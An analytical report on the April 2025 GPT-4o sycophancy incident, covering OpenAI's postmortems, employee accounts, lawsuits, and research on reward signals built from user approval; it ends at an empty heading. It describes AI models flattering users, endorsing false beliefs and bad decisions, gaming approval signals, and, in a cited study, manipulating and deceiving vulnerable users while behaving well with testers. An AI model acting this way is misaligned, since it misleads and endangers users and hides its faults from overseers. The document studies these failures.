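The failed checks explain how the model reached users but not why it was sycophantic, since tests that can't detect sycophancy will miss it whether it comes from a reward signal or a system prompt. OpenAI also didn't say which system prompt the model used during the tests. If it differed from the launch prompt, that might partly explain the good results. OpenAI's own explanation, that its evaluations weren't broad or deep enough, would work even if the prompts were the same.

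### What OpenAI promised to change

In April, OpenAI promised to revise how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add guardrails for honesty, expand its evaluations and let more people test models before release. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities and influence their conversations through real-time feedback. It was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior.

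Letting users choose a personality addresses differences in taste, not the problem that alarmed people. OpenAI reasoned that no single default could suit everyone, which is true of warmth or the number of emoji, but a reply congratulating someone for stopping their medication is bad advice in any personality.

In May, OpenAI mainly promised changes to testing and release. It said it would now block launches over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other tests, including those for compliance with the Model Spec. Volunteers would try some updates in an optional "alpha" phase. OpenAI also said it would make people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a more meaningful part of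 its safety work.

The May list contains no promise about the thumbs signal, which OpenAI had just named as a likely contributor. OpenAI didn't say whether it would remove the signal, reduce its weight, or keep it and rely on better tests. Its closest commitment was the general one it made in April about long-term satisfaction, before it told the public that the signal was new.

Outsiders also had doubts about the remedies. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Fortune (2025) that targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025) that people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it, and that later models would flatter more skillfully. The promised tests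 could miss that subtler flattery if they were built around April's gushing praise.

OpenAI also promised to communicate better. It admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Yet Altman had announced the update on X on Friday 25 April. OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It had mentioned neither the new reward signal nor the fresher data in its entry for that day. OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

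### How complete the account is

Most early readers thought the May post was much better than the April one. Willison had called the April post "relatively thin" and found its existence more notable than its content. He was delighted with the longer May post, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Constellation Research made the same comparison and credited OpenAI for its transparency. Lambert expected people to cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading AI company decides whether to release a model.

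In a Georgetown Law brief three months after the rollback, four former technology officials from US government agencies complained that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for independent verification. They asked who had approved the update, how it had scored on OpenAI's internal measures and what score a model needed for release. They also asked which training data and model parameters OpenAI had changed afterwards, and how it had tested the result.

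These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the admirers were mostly praising the description of the release process, while the Georgetown authors were asking for evidence and for details of the remedy. The table below breaks an attribution account into its elements so that each can be judged separately. "Present" means OpenAI gave the essentials, and "partial" means it addressed the matter but left out something an outsider would need to assess it.

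| Element | In OpenAI's two posts | What OpenAI included or left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Timeline** | Present | Dates for the release, prompt patch and rollback, but not for testing or approval |
| **What changed** | Partial | Three areas of change and one new reward signal, with other changes unnamed |
| **Causal mechanism** | Partial | A weakened primary signal and feedback that favors agreement, but no explanation of how fresher data or the memory changes contributed |
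| **Supporting evidence** | Absent | No measurements or experiments |
| **Failure of detection** | Present | The types of check, their general results and the missing sycophancy test |
| **Release decision** | Present | The arguments on each side and an admission of error, but not who decided |
| **Temporary remedy** | Partial | The timing and purpose of the prompt patch, but not its text or measured effect |
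| **Lasting remedy** | Partial | A completed rollback and promises about testing, but little about rewards |
| **Stated uncertainty** | Present | Explicit hedges on the causal claims |
| **Correction of earlier statements** | Absent | No mention of the system-message explanation or of Altman's remark about several updates |

The most serious gap is the lack of sycophancy rates for the April update. OpenAI had an excuse on 2 May, because it hadn't been measuring sycophancy before releases. By August it had a test, and it published scores for a recent GPT-4o and two GPT-5 models in the GPT-5 system card. It left out the April update, which would have been the most informative comparison for this episode.

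OpenAI also withheld the relative weights of its reward signals. The weights alone would mean little, because the effect of a weight of 0.2 depends on how widely each signal's scores vary. OpenAI could instead publish an ablation, reporting how often the model was sycophantic when trained with and without the thumbs signal, with everything else the same. That would reveal more about the cause while disclosing less about OpenAI's training methods.

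OpenAI quoted neither the old system prompt nor the new one, and its release notes have no separate entry for the Sunday patch. But on 12 May it did announce an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions, so that the model would call the image generator when users wanted a picture.

Without corrections, people had several official or semi-official explanations and no guidance on how they fit together. The day before the April post, McLaughlin had blamed the system message. Fortune reported that Altman had blamed "the last couple of" updates, but both posts concerned a single update. OpenAI may have considered McLaughlin's explanation and rejected it, or thought the prompt had contributed a little. It could have clarified this with a sentence in the May post.

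OpenAI came closest to addressing the matter in the GPT-5 system card, where it wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in post-training. That is a reason to fix sycophancy through training, and it makes it somewhat more plausible that training caused the fault. But the statement is general and gives no figures, and a system prompt can still cause a fault even if it has less influence than training.

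In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it had withdrawn the new version of GPT-4o and had "also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production". That model was the earlier version, so it too apparently ran under a changed prompt. If so, users got the older weights and new instructions together, and the improvement they noticed after 29 April can't be credited to the rollback alone.

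## What employees and court filings add

OpenAI's two posts don't identify the people or teams who judged the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described some of them in their New York Times investigation of November 2025. Some of the employees they interviewed spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

### How OpenAI chose HH

Engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI then A/B tested the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A candidate that staff came to call HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. In its postmortem, OpenAI had written only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

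Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, but by Sunday 27 April had decided to withdraw it. On Monday, staff gathered in an improvised war room to find out what had gone wrong. They concluded that training had given too much weight to the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked.

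Hill and Valentino-DeVries give different support for each part of this account:

| Claim | Stated source |
|---|---|
| **Users preferred HH and returned to it more often** | Four employees |
| **Model Behavior thought HH felt off** | One member of the team |
| **The team opened a Slack channel on sycophancy** | Three employees |
| **Training had overweighted exchanges that users liked** | None given for this claim |

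The first three claims concern things that staff could have seen for themselves, and anonymous accounts can be good evidence of such things, especially when several agree. The last claim is a conclusion about cause, and an employee may know that colleagues reached it without knowing whether they were right. The claim is also not independent of OpenAI's own explanation, which employees had been able to read for six months when the article appeared.

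It is also simpler than OpenAI's explanation, which attributed the problem to a combination of changes rather than a single cause. The teams "examined the ingredients" of HH, which might mean that they ran experiments or only that they reviewed the list of what was new. OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday, a day after the war room met, so the teams had little time to retrain anything. If engineers had already trained some of the rejected candidates without the new thumbs signal, they could have compared those with HH more quickly, but it isn't known whether anyone did.

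The employees' account weakens the prompt explanation. OpenAI presumably ran the candidates under the same system prompt during the A/B tests, since otherwise it couldn't have compared them fairly. If so, HH's higher return rate came from its weights. The Model Behavior team also complained about the excessive validation before the public launch, so a last-minute prompt change can't have created it.

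OpenAI had apparently decided to withdraw HH by the time it pushed the prompt patch late on Sunday, so the rollback doesn't show that the patch had failed. On Monday, the day the teams met to look for the cause, Aidan McLaughlin blamed the system message. His explanation may have been an early guess that the investigation's findings replaced.

### Whether anyone had flagged sycophancy

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, which is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel on the subject. Both could be true if "flagged" refers to the testers' instructions. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch, took it that way in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which reported that the testers were told to focus on tone and style and given no explicit instructions about sycophancy. In that case, the Model Behavior team could have noticed the problem without being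 asked to look for it.

OpenAI also said that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, which sounds like a description of what they reported. The accounts may differ partly in vocabulary, since a tester who complains that a model gushes is criticizing its tone but also describing sycophancy. The team may also have discussed the problem on Slack without entering a formal objection in the release process.

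Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before the release decision but don't say when the team opened it. If the team opened it before the decision, OpenAI understated what its staff had noticed, though its sentence could still be literally correct. If the team opened it after users began complaining, there is no conflict. The opening date and the first few messages would show which is true.

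Later summaries made the warning sound stronger than the Times had reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the Model Behavior team "warned against the release" and management approved it to prioritize engagement metrics. The Times reported only that the team said HH felt off and that performance metrics outweighed this concern. It did not report that the team had asked OpenAI to stop the launch.

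### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback restored GG, the late-March version, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

Those gains are another reason to doubt The Batch's claim that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024. The Batch gives no source and may have taken the version's name from OpenAI's dated versions for developers, which didn't necessarily match what ChatGPT was running.

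The trouble may have started before GG. In March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this was "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

Users' preferences may already have been shaping GPT-4o in another way. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The article gives no date for this practice. If it began before April, that would help explain why OpenAI first described learning from users as routine and later called the thumbs signal new. It would also mean that removing the thumbs signal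 didn't remove user approval from the training.

### Training error or pressure for engagement

Lambert wrote in May 2025 that a surprising number of respected people in his circles thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction, but he called it a simple training and evaluation error. People who train model behavior at the leading labs had told him that user retention wasn't "remotely on their radar". They had more immediate problems, such as deciding how permissive a model should be on sensitive topics. He also thought that OpenAI's culture favored useful output over engagement, and that many people at these labs don't experience a model as average users do, because they use carefully written prompts or more advanced versions.

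The evidence for engagement pressure comes mainly from how OpenAI ran ChatGPT as a product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. HH did well on that measure, and OpenAI released it despite the Model Behavior team's doubts. The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" meant to compete with human interaction. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and tracked return rates because they show whether ChatGPT is useful.

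Some of the evidence people cite for this motive is too late to explain the April decision. Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI cared about usage after the episode, but not why it released HH six months earlier.

Lambert's sources and the Times reporters' sources may both be right, because they were describing different jobs. The people training a model can ignore retention while the people choosing which version to release favor it. Suppose engineers make four versions that score equally well on every formal test but give sycophantic answers 10, 15, 20 and 40 percent of the time. If flattered users come back more often and the company releases the version with the highest return rate, it will release the most sycophantic one, even if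 nobody wanted a sycophantic model or measured sycophancy.

In that example the sycophancy is in the weights, but fixing the reward signals might not prevent it, since OpenAI could again select the most flattering candidate in the next round of A/B tests. A purely technical explanation could miss this, so the employees' account is useful whatever OpenAI's motive was. The account doesn't establish intent, which would require evidence that decision-makers knew the model was flattering users and kept the flattery because it brought users back.

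### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs have made the strongest claims about intent. On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, according to Fortune (2025).

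Those warnings are easy to confuse with Model Behavior's doubts about HH, but the alleged early release was the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the April update. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the litigation centers on that launch. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch a day before Google presented Gemini. If true, this would show haste in 2024, but it wouldn't explain why ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering in April 2025.

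The plaintiffs also have little reason to concentrate on HH, which was live for only a few days. Kristie Carrier, who sued in June 2026, alleges that her daughter Alice confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT over about 18 months. GG, ChatGPT's default model before and after HH, may matter more to cases like hers. In their petition to have the first cases handled together, the lawyers wrote that all the cases involved the same product "and even version". That is true only if GPT-4o counts as one version, but tracing a fault in training requires treating it as several, because each update changed the weights.

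In the petition, the lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through features including a persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Their list mixes configuration with behavior that probably comes from training. This makes sense in a product liability case, where the question is whether the product as a whole was unreasonably dangerous. A jury could find ChatGPT defective without deciding whether the fault was in its weights, its prompt or its memory.

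The same problem affects the before-and-after comparison in Allan Brooks's case. His lawyers write in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that he had used earlier versions for months without incident, and that ChatGPT's tone and behavior changed after GPT-4o arrived. They also mention the product's ability to track past conversations. A change in Brooks's experience could therefore come from new weights, memory or how he used the chatbot.

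Another plaintiff, an anonymous woman whose former boyfriend allegedly stalked her, claims that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to never say no" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, 2026). Under OpenAI's published rules, the model was supposed to do the opposite. Its replies to the man could show that it broke those rules, but only evidence from inside the company could show that OpenAI intended it to.

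### What the courts have decided

The main ruling so far is procedural. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate related cases before one judge and recommended San Francisco as the site. Coordination is for efficiency and does not decide whether the claims are true. Murphy listed 12 cases and left out a thirteenth because the court had no proof that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. The omitted case probably explains why The Decoder reported that a judge had consolidated 13. IBTimes UK counted at least 18 suits in the proceeding by June.

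Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned, and barred motions over discovery, the process in which each side can demand the other's documents. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on the cause of the April update, and no public internal document about it from these cases.

State governments have since sued OpenAI as well. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, eight more states sued on 14 October, and California's attorney general followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement.

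The suits add less evidence than their number suggests. The eight states share counsel, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The private plaintiffs also reuse text. Tech Justice Law Project's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that Altman knowingly accelerated the 2024 launch while bypassing safety protocols, and the group's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains almost the same sentence.

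In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim to have witnessed them. Part of its account of Altman's character comes from a New Yorker article, so the complaint and the article shouldn't be counted as separate sources for that part.

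A complaint can prove what a plaintiff alleged and when, and it can reproduce documents that are evidence in their own right, such as chat logs. Those logs may show what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person, but not which reward signal or system prompt led to it. Whether the replies caused someone's death or delusion is a separate question, which a court could answer without examining how OpenAI trained the model.

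Investigators may get closer to the cause. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The most useful records would be HH's training recipe, the results for the rejected candidates, the system prompts used in the tests and the messages in Model Behavior's Slack channel. Even if OpenAI hands them over, the public may not see them unless the states use them in court or publish their findings.

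## Theory and experiments on training with user approval

HH's training recipe is still private, but outsiders can study the mechanism that OpenAI's postmortem said had probably amplified the sycophancy, a reward signal based on users' ratings. Researchers have worked out mathematically when such a signal makes a model more sycophantic, and engineers at Meta have trained chatbots on their own users' reactions and published the results.

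### Turning clicks into a reward

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, and training adjusts them until they tend to give the higher score to the answer a person preferred. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. If d is answer A's score minus answer B's, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead raises A's chance to 73 percent.

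A reward model can also learn from single clicks by treating each one as a label. Given a conversation and its latest answer, the model estimates the probability that the user would click thumbs-up. Training can then use that estimate to score several drafts of the same reply, even though no user compared them.

Han, Chen and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, that reward models lose little accuracy when trained on single ratings. They took a public dataset of paired answers, randomly kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it good or bad according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single labels was about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the intact pairs. The gap shrank as the amount of data grew, and OpenAI was unlikely to run short of data. However, the test was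 easier than learning from real user ratings, because each label came from a person who had seen both answers, while someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT has usually seen only one.

Pairs also help because both answers follow the same conversation with the same user, so only the answers can explain the choice. A click on a single answer may instead reflect the topic or the user's mood. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in Meta's chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict clicks from the activity without judging the answer. These reward models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

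These shortcuts don't favor flattery by themselves. If every answer to a romantic prompt gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when training compares those answers. But a reward model that predicts clicks mainly from the topic has learned less about what makes an answer good.

### Who clicks, and when

Lambert wrote that he had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up in a chatbot, though he thought frustration easily explained thumbs-down. OpenAI gave no figures for ChatGPT in its posts. The closest public figures come from Han and colleagues, who studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand received a heart. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

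A reward model trained on such data learns from a small and unusually emotional share of chatbot interactions. The Meta team found that its model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also penalized some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

Nie and colleagues found that users tended not to click thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and clicked later when it gave a concrete answer. A reward model trained on those clicks therefore favored long answers over questions. That bias matters when a user says they have stopped taking their medication, because a good reply would probably begin by asking what happened.

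Training on user approval can also favor engagement without anyone intending it. Han's team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. These correlations may arise because people who enjoy a chatbot both click more and return more. Still, a team that trains on clicks may be selecting for return visits even if, as Lambert's sources told him, it does not consider retention.

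Another peculiarity of thumbs ratings is that the person who rates a reply is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, wrote in a post that Lambert quotes that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". Someone who asks about their own business plan is invested in it, unlike a hired rater who compares two replies to a stranger's plan.

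Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call a similar idea the author-coupling conjecture. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model built from people's judgments.) They suggest that a rater might prefer agreement because it feels more supportive or because the rater shares the mistake. In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says they think it does. A user who believes this could sincerely rate the correct answer as wrong, with no wish for flattery. An independent rater might hold the same belief, but the user who has just stated it almost certainly does. Neither Schulman nor Shapira's team tested the idea by training one model on users' own ratings and another on strangers' ratings of the same answers.

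### How two harmless changes can tip a reward

OpenAI's explanation also depends on several changes that had looked beneficial separately. Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each answer by

R = w₁P + w₂F

where P is the score from the primary signal, F is the score from user feedback, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.3 on F, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on P and 0.9 on F. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer wins by 0.65 to 0.62.

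Now suppose that some other change to the training raises the flattering answer's P from 0.5 to 0.6. The table gives the frank answer's total first and the flattering answer's second:

| | P counts alone | P weighted 0.7, F weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering answer's P is 0.5** | 0.80 to 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.62 |
| **Flattering answer's P is 0.6** | 0.80 to 0.60 | 0.65 to 0.69 |

The frank answer loses only when both changes are present, so an engineer who tested them separately and checked only which answer won would approve both.

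When the weights add up to 1, the flattering answer wins once the weight on F exceeds the frank answer's lead on P divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on F. This threshold is at first 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third, so a weight of 0.3 is just safe. After the other change it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter, and the same weight is too high. Even before that change, adding F shrinks the frank answer's lead from 0.30 to 0.03, as the first row of the table shows, so engineers who recorded the size of the lead would have seen how little room was left.

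The example also illustrates OpenAI's claim that the changes weakened its primary signal. Adding F reduces P's influence even if P itself stays the same, because P then determines only part of the reward instead of all of it.

Lambert made a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". The formula doesn't support "always", because training optimizes the total reward, R. But a model can add a compliment to almost any reply, while finding the flaw in a business plan takes skill. If both raise R by the same amount, the model is likely to learn to give compliments sooner.

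### From a small lead to a common behavior

A lead of 0.04 looks too small to matter, but training acts on it again and again. Shapira and colleagues analyze this with a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which the model seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. A number called β (beta) expresses the strength of the optimization. The larger it is, the further the model will move for a given gain in reward. If training runs to completion, the odds of one answer against another change by a simple rule:

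new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Suppose the model starts out giving the flattering answer 10 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. The table applies the rule to the totals from the worked example, before and after the second change tips the balance:

| β | Frank answer leads by 0.03 | Flattering answer leads by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (no training)** | 10% | 10% |
| **10** | 7.6% | 14% |
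| **50** | 2.4% | 45% |
| **100** | 0.6% | 86% |

At β = 50, shifting the rewards by only 0.07 takes the model from flattering one time in 41 to flattering almost half the time. More training suppresses flattery in the left column, which is one way to read OpenAI's phrase about "holding sycophancy in check", while the same amount of training makes flattery common in the right column. These figures can't predict what happened to GPT-4o, because they describe an idealized limit that real training only approaches, and β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. But they show why a modest change in a training recipe could produce a change that users noticed within a day.

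Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model drafts N answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If one draft in ten is flattering and flattering drafts always score higher, the system selects a flattering answer from 32 drafts with probability 1 − 0.9³², or about 97 percent. OpenAI did something similar with whole models when it picked HH from a handful of candidates after an A/B test.

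### The conditions for amplification

Real prompts have far more than two possible answers, and Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. They give each answer a value of 1 if it endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in the model's average value as

covariance of the value with e^(βr), divided by the average of e^(βr)

where r is the reward and both quantities refer to the starting model's answers. In plain terms, training makes agreement more common if the answers that agree are overrepresented among those with high rewards, and less common if they are underrepresented.

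The second theorem covers gentle optimization, under which agreement increases if agreeing answers receive a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Strong optimization can reverse this result, because e^(βr) grows so fast that a few answers with extreme scores outweigh all the rest. So even if corrections score better on average, a developer can't be sure that heavy training will favor them.

The change also depends on the starting model, since it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that model's probability of agreeing. If the model never endorses a certain false belief, the reward has nothing to amplify, and the effect is largest when the model agrees about half the time. Sycophancy already present in GPT-4o before April would have made amplification easier.

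These results take the reward as given, so they apply equally to a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of answers, one learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or a weighted sum of the two. The team's explanation of why a reward favors agreement is narrower because it assumes that raters compared pairs of answers. In that setting, the reward favors agreement on average when raters do, with their preference measured by the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one.

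A reward learned from users' choices can favor correcting them even if they choose agreement more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60 percent chance of beating a correction, while the tenth is so bad that it has a 2 percent chance. Agreement wins about 54 percent of comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are about 0.41 for each ordinary answer and −3.89 for the bad one. These average slightly below zero across all ten, so the learned reward favors correction. A survey showing that most people prefer flattery most of the time therefore wouldn't prove that training on their choices makes a model flatter them.

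According to Shapira's team, Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Lambert calls it the seminal paper on the subject. The finding came from paired comparisons, which shows that a company can pick up the preference the mechanism depends on without collecting thumbs data.

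Shapira's team then measured how often reward models favor agreement with the user in practice. They took general-knowledge prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the team kept only the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

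So even these ordinary reward models, trained on human comparisons, favored the user's mistake on a large minority of questions. They favored the truth on most, which fits the idea of a primary signal that usually restrains sycophancy but sometimes fails to. The team produced the two kinds of response by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and they acknowledge that the supportive ones may have scored well because they sounded encouraging rather than because they agreed. The largest of the three reward models had 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than OpenAI's.

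### Correcting the reward

If a reward favors agreement, the obvious remedy is to reduce the reward for answers that agree. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing sycophancy while keeping the trained model as close as possible to what it would otherwise have been. In the worked example, the deduction is 0.04, the amount by which the flattering answer's reward exceeds the other answer's. The two answers then earn the same reward, and flattery stays at 10 percent however long training continues.

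This correction prevents training from amplifying sycophancy but doesn't remove the sycophancy a model already had. At β = 50, the original reward, which scored the frank answer higher, would have cut flattery to 2.4 percent, so a company that applied the deduction would still get more flattery than one that had never tipped the reward toward it. The correction also requires a detector for answers that endorse a false belief. Such detectors make mistakes, which training may exploit. Shapira's team proved that their correction is the minimal one but didn't train a model with it.

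Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a cruder penalty. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the poem. A model that judged only the poem would be equally positive either way, so they measured sycophancy by how much more positive the feedback became when the user liked it. This test is closer to the April flattery than a quiz question is, because feedback on a poem has no correct answer.

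They then sampled up to 32 responses at a time and kept the one a public reward model scored highest. The more responses they sampled, the more sycophantic the selected feedback became. When they subtracted a penalty based on signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity, sampling more responses made the feedback less sycophantic. Only the scoring rule changed between the two tests, while the language model's weights and the prompts stayed the same. This makes the result unusually clean evidence that a reward can either increase or reduce sycophancy. But Papadatos and Freedman selected among finished answers and never retrained the language model.

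### Training on simulated and real users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

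That result matters for testing as well as training. If a model manipulated half of its conversations with the vulnerable 2 percent and none of the others, the overall rate would be 1 percent, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would probably see nothing. The April fault doesn't look like this, because ordinary users such as the Fortune reporter noticed it too. The simulated users also give approval according to rules the experimenters chose, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from exploitable feedback, but not how exploitable real people are.

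Meta's engineers had real people. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and setting the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of training prompts, so the system didn't add the three scores for a single answer as the formula above does. The team then gave the versions to randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each:

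| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in hearts received** | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| **Average helpfulness score** | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| **Unsafe answers in safety tests** | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| **Replies containing "bye"** | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is well beyond chance, though hearts remained rare, rising from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. The smaller increase is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent.

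As the weight on hearts rose, replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a chat. The version with the highest weight learned this shortcut and began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished talking.

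This is the best public evidence that approval training can change a deployed chatbot's manner while its helpfulness declines. It also reproduces a weakness in OpenAI's release process. The version that won the A/B test on hearts alone said goodbye at the wrong moment and had the lowest helpfulness score. The engineers noticed because they checked other measures and read the conversations, and they preferred the middle version. However, they didn't measure sycophancy. A warmer tone isn't sycophantic in itself, and the results don't show whether the model became more likely to endorse bad plans or false beliefs.

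Nie and colleagues' work is closer to the April case because it used thumbs-up clicks. They developed 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots and tried several reward models that predicted users' reactions. In a small study, the thumbs-up model mostly agreed with their main reward model, which was trained on paid raters' comparisons. But they judged the thumbs-up model unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. They wrote that this reproduced the sycophancy problem identified in ChatGPT.

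The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the team gave no sycophancy rates, and their examples of flattery, "thank you" and "have a good night", are ordinary courtesies. They were also writing after OpenAI's postmortem, which may have influenced their choice of label. Their decision is more informative than their label, because a company with strong commercial reasons to please users tried this signal and chose not to optimize for it directly. They used it only to help rank candidate answers, from which they chose examples for the model to imitate. OpenAI may have used clicks in a similarly indirect way before April.

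One of Meta's failures suggests a way to catch such problems early. The team kept two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and one on internal conversations. The public reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the old model's 70.7 percent of the time, but the internal one did so only 43.7 percent of the time. Engagement depth then fell by 2.9 percent in the A/B test. After that, the team treated a wide gap between the two scores, or an unusually high score on either, as a sign that training had gone too far.

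### Between these experiments and GPT-4o

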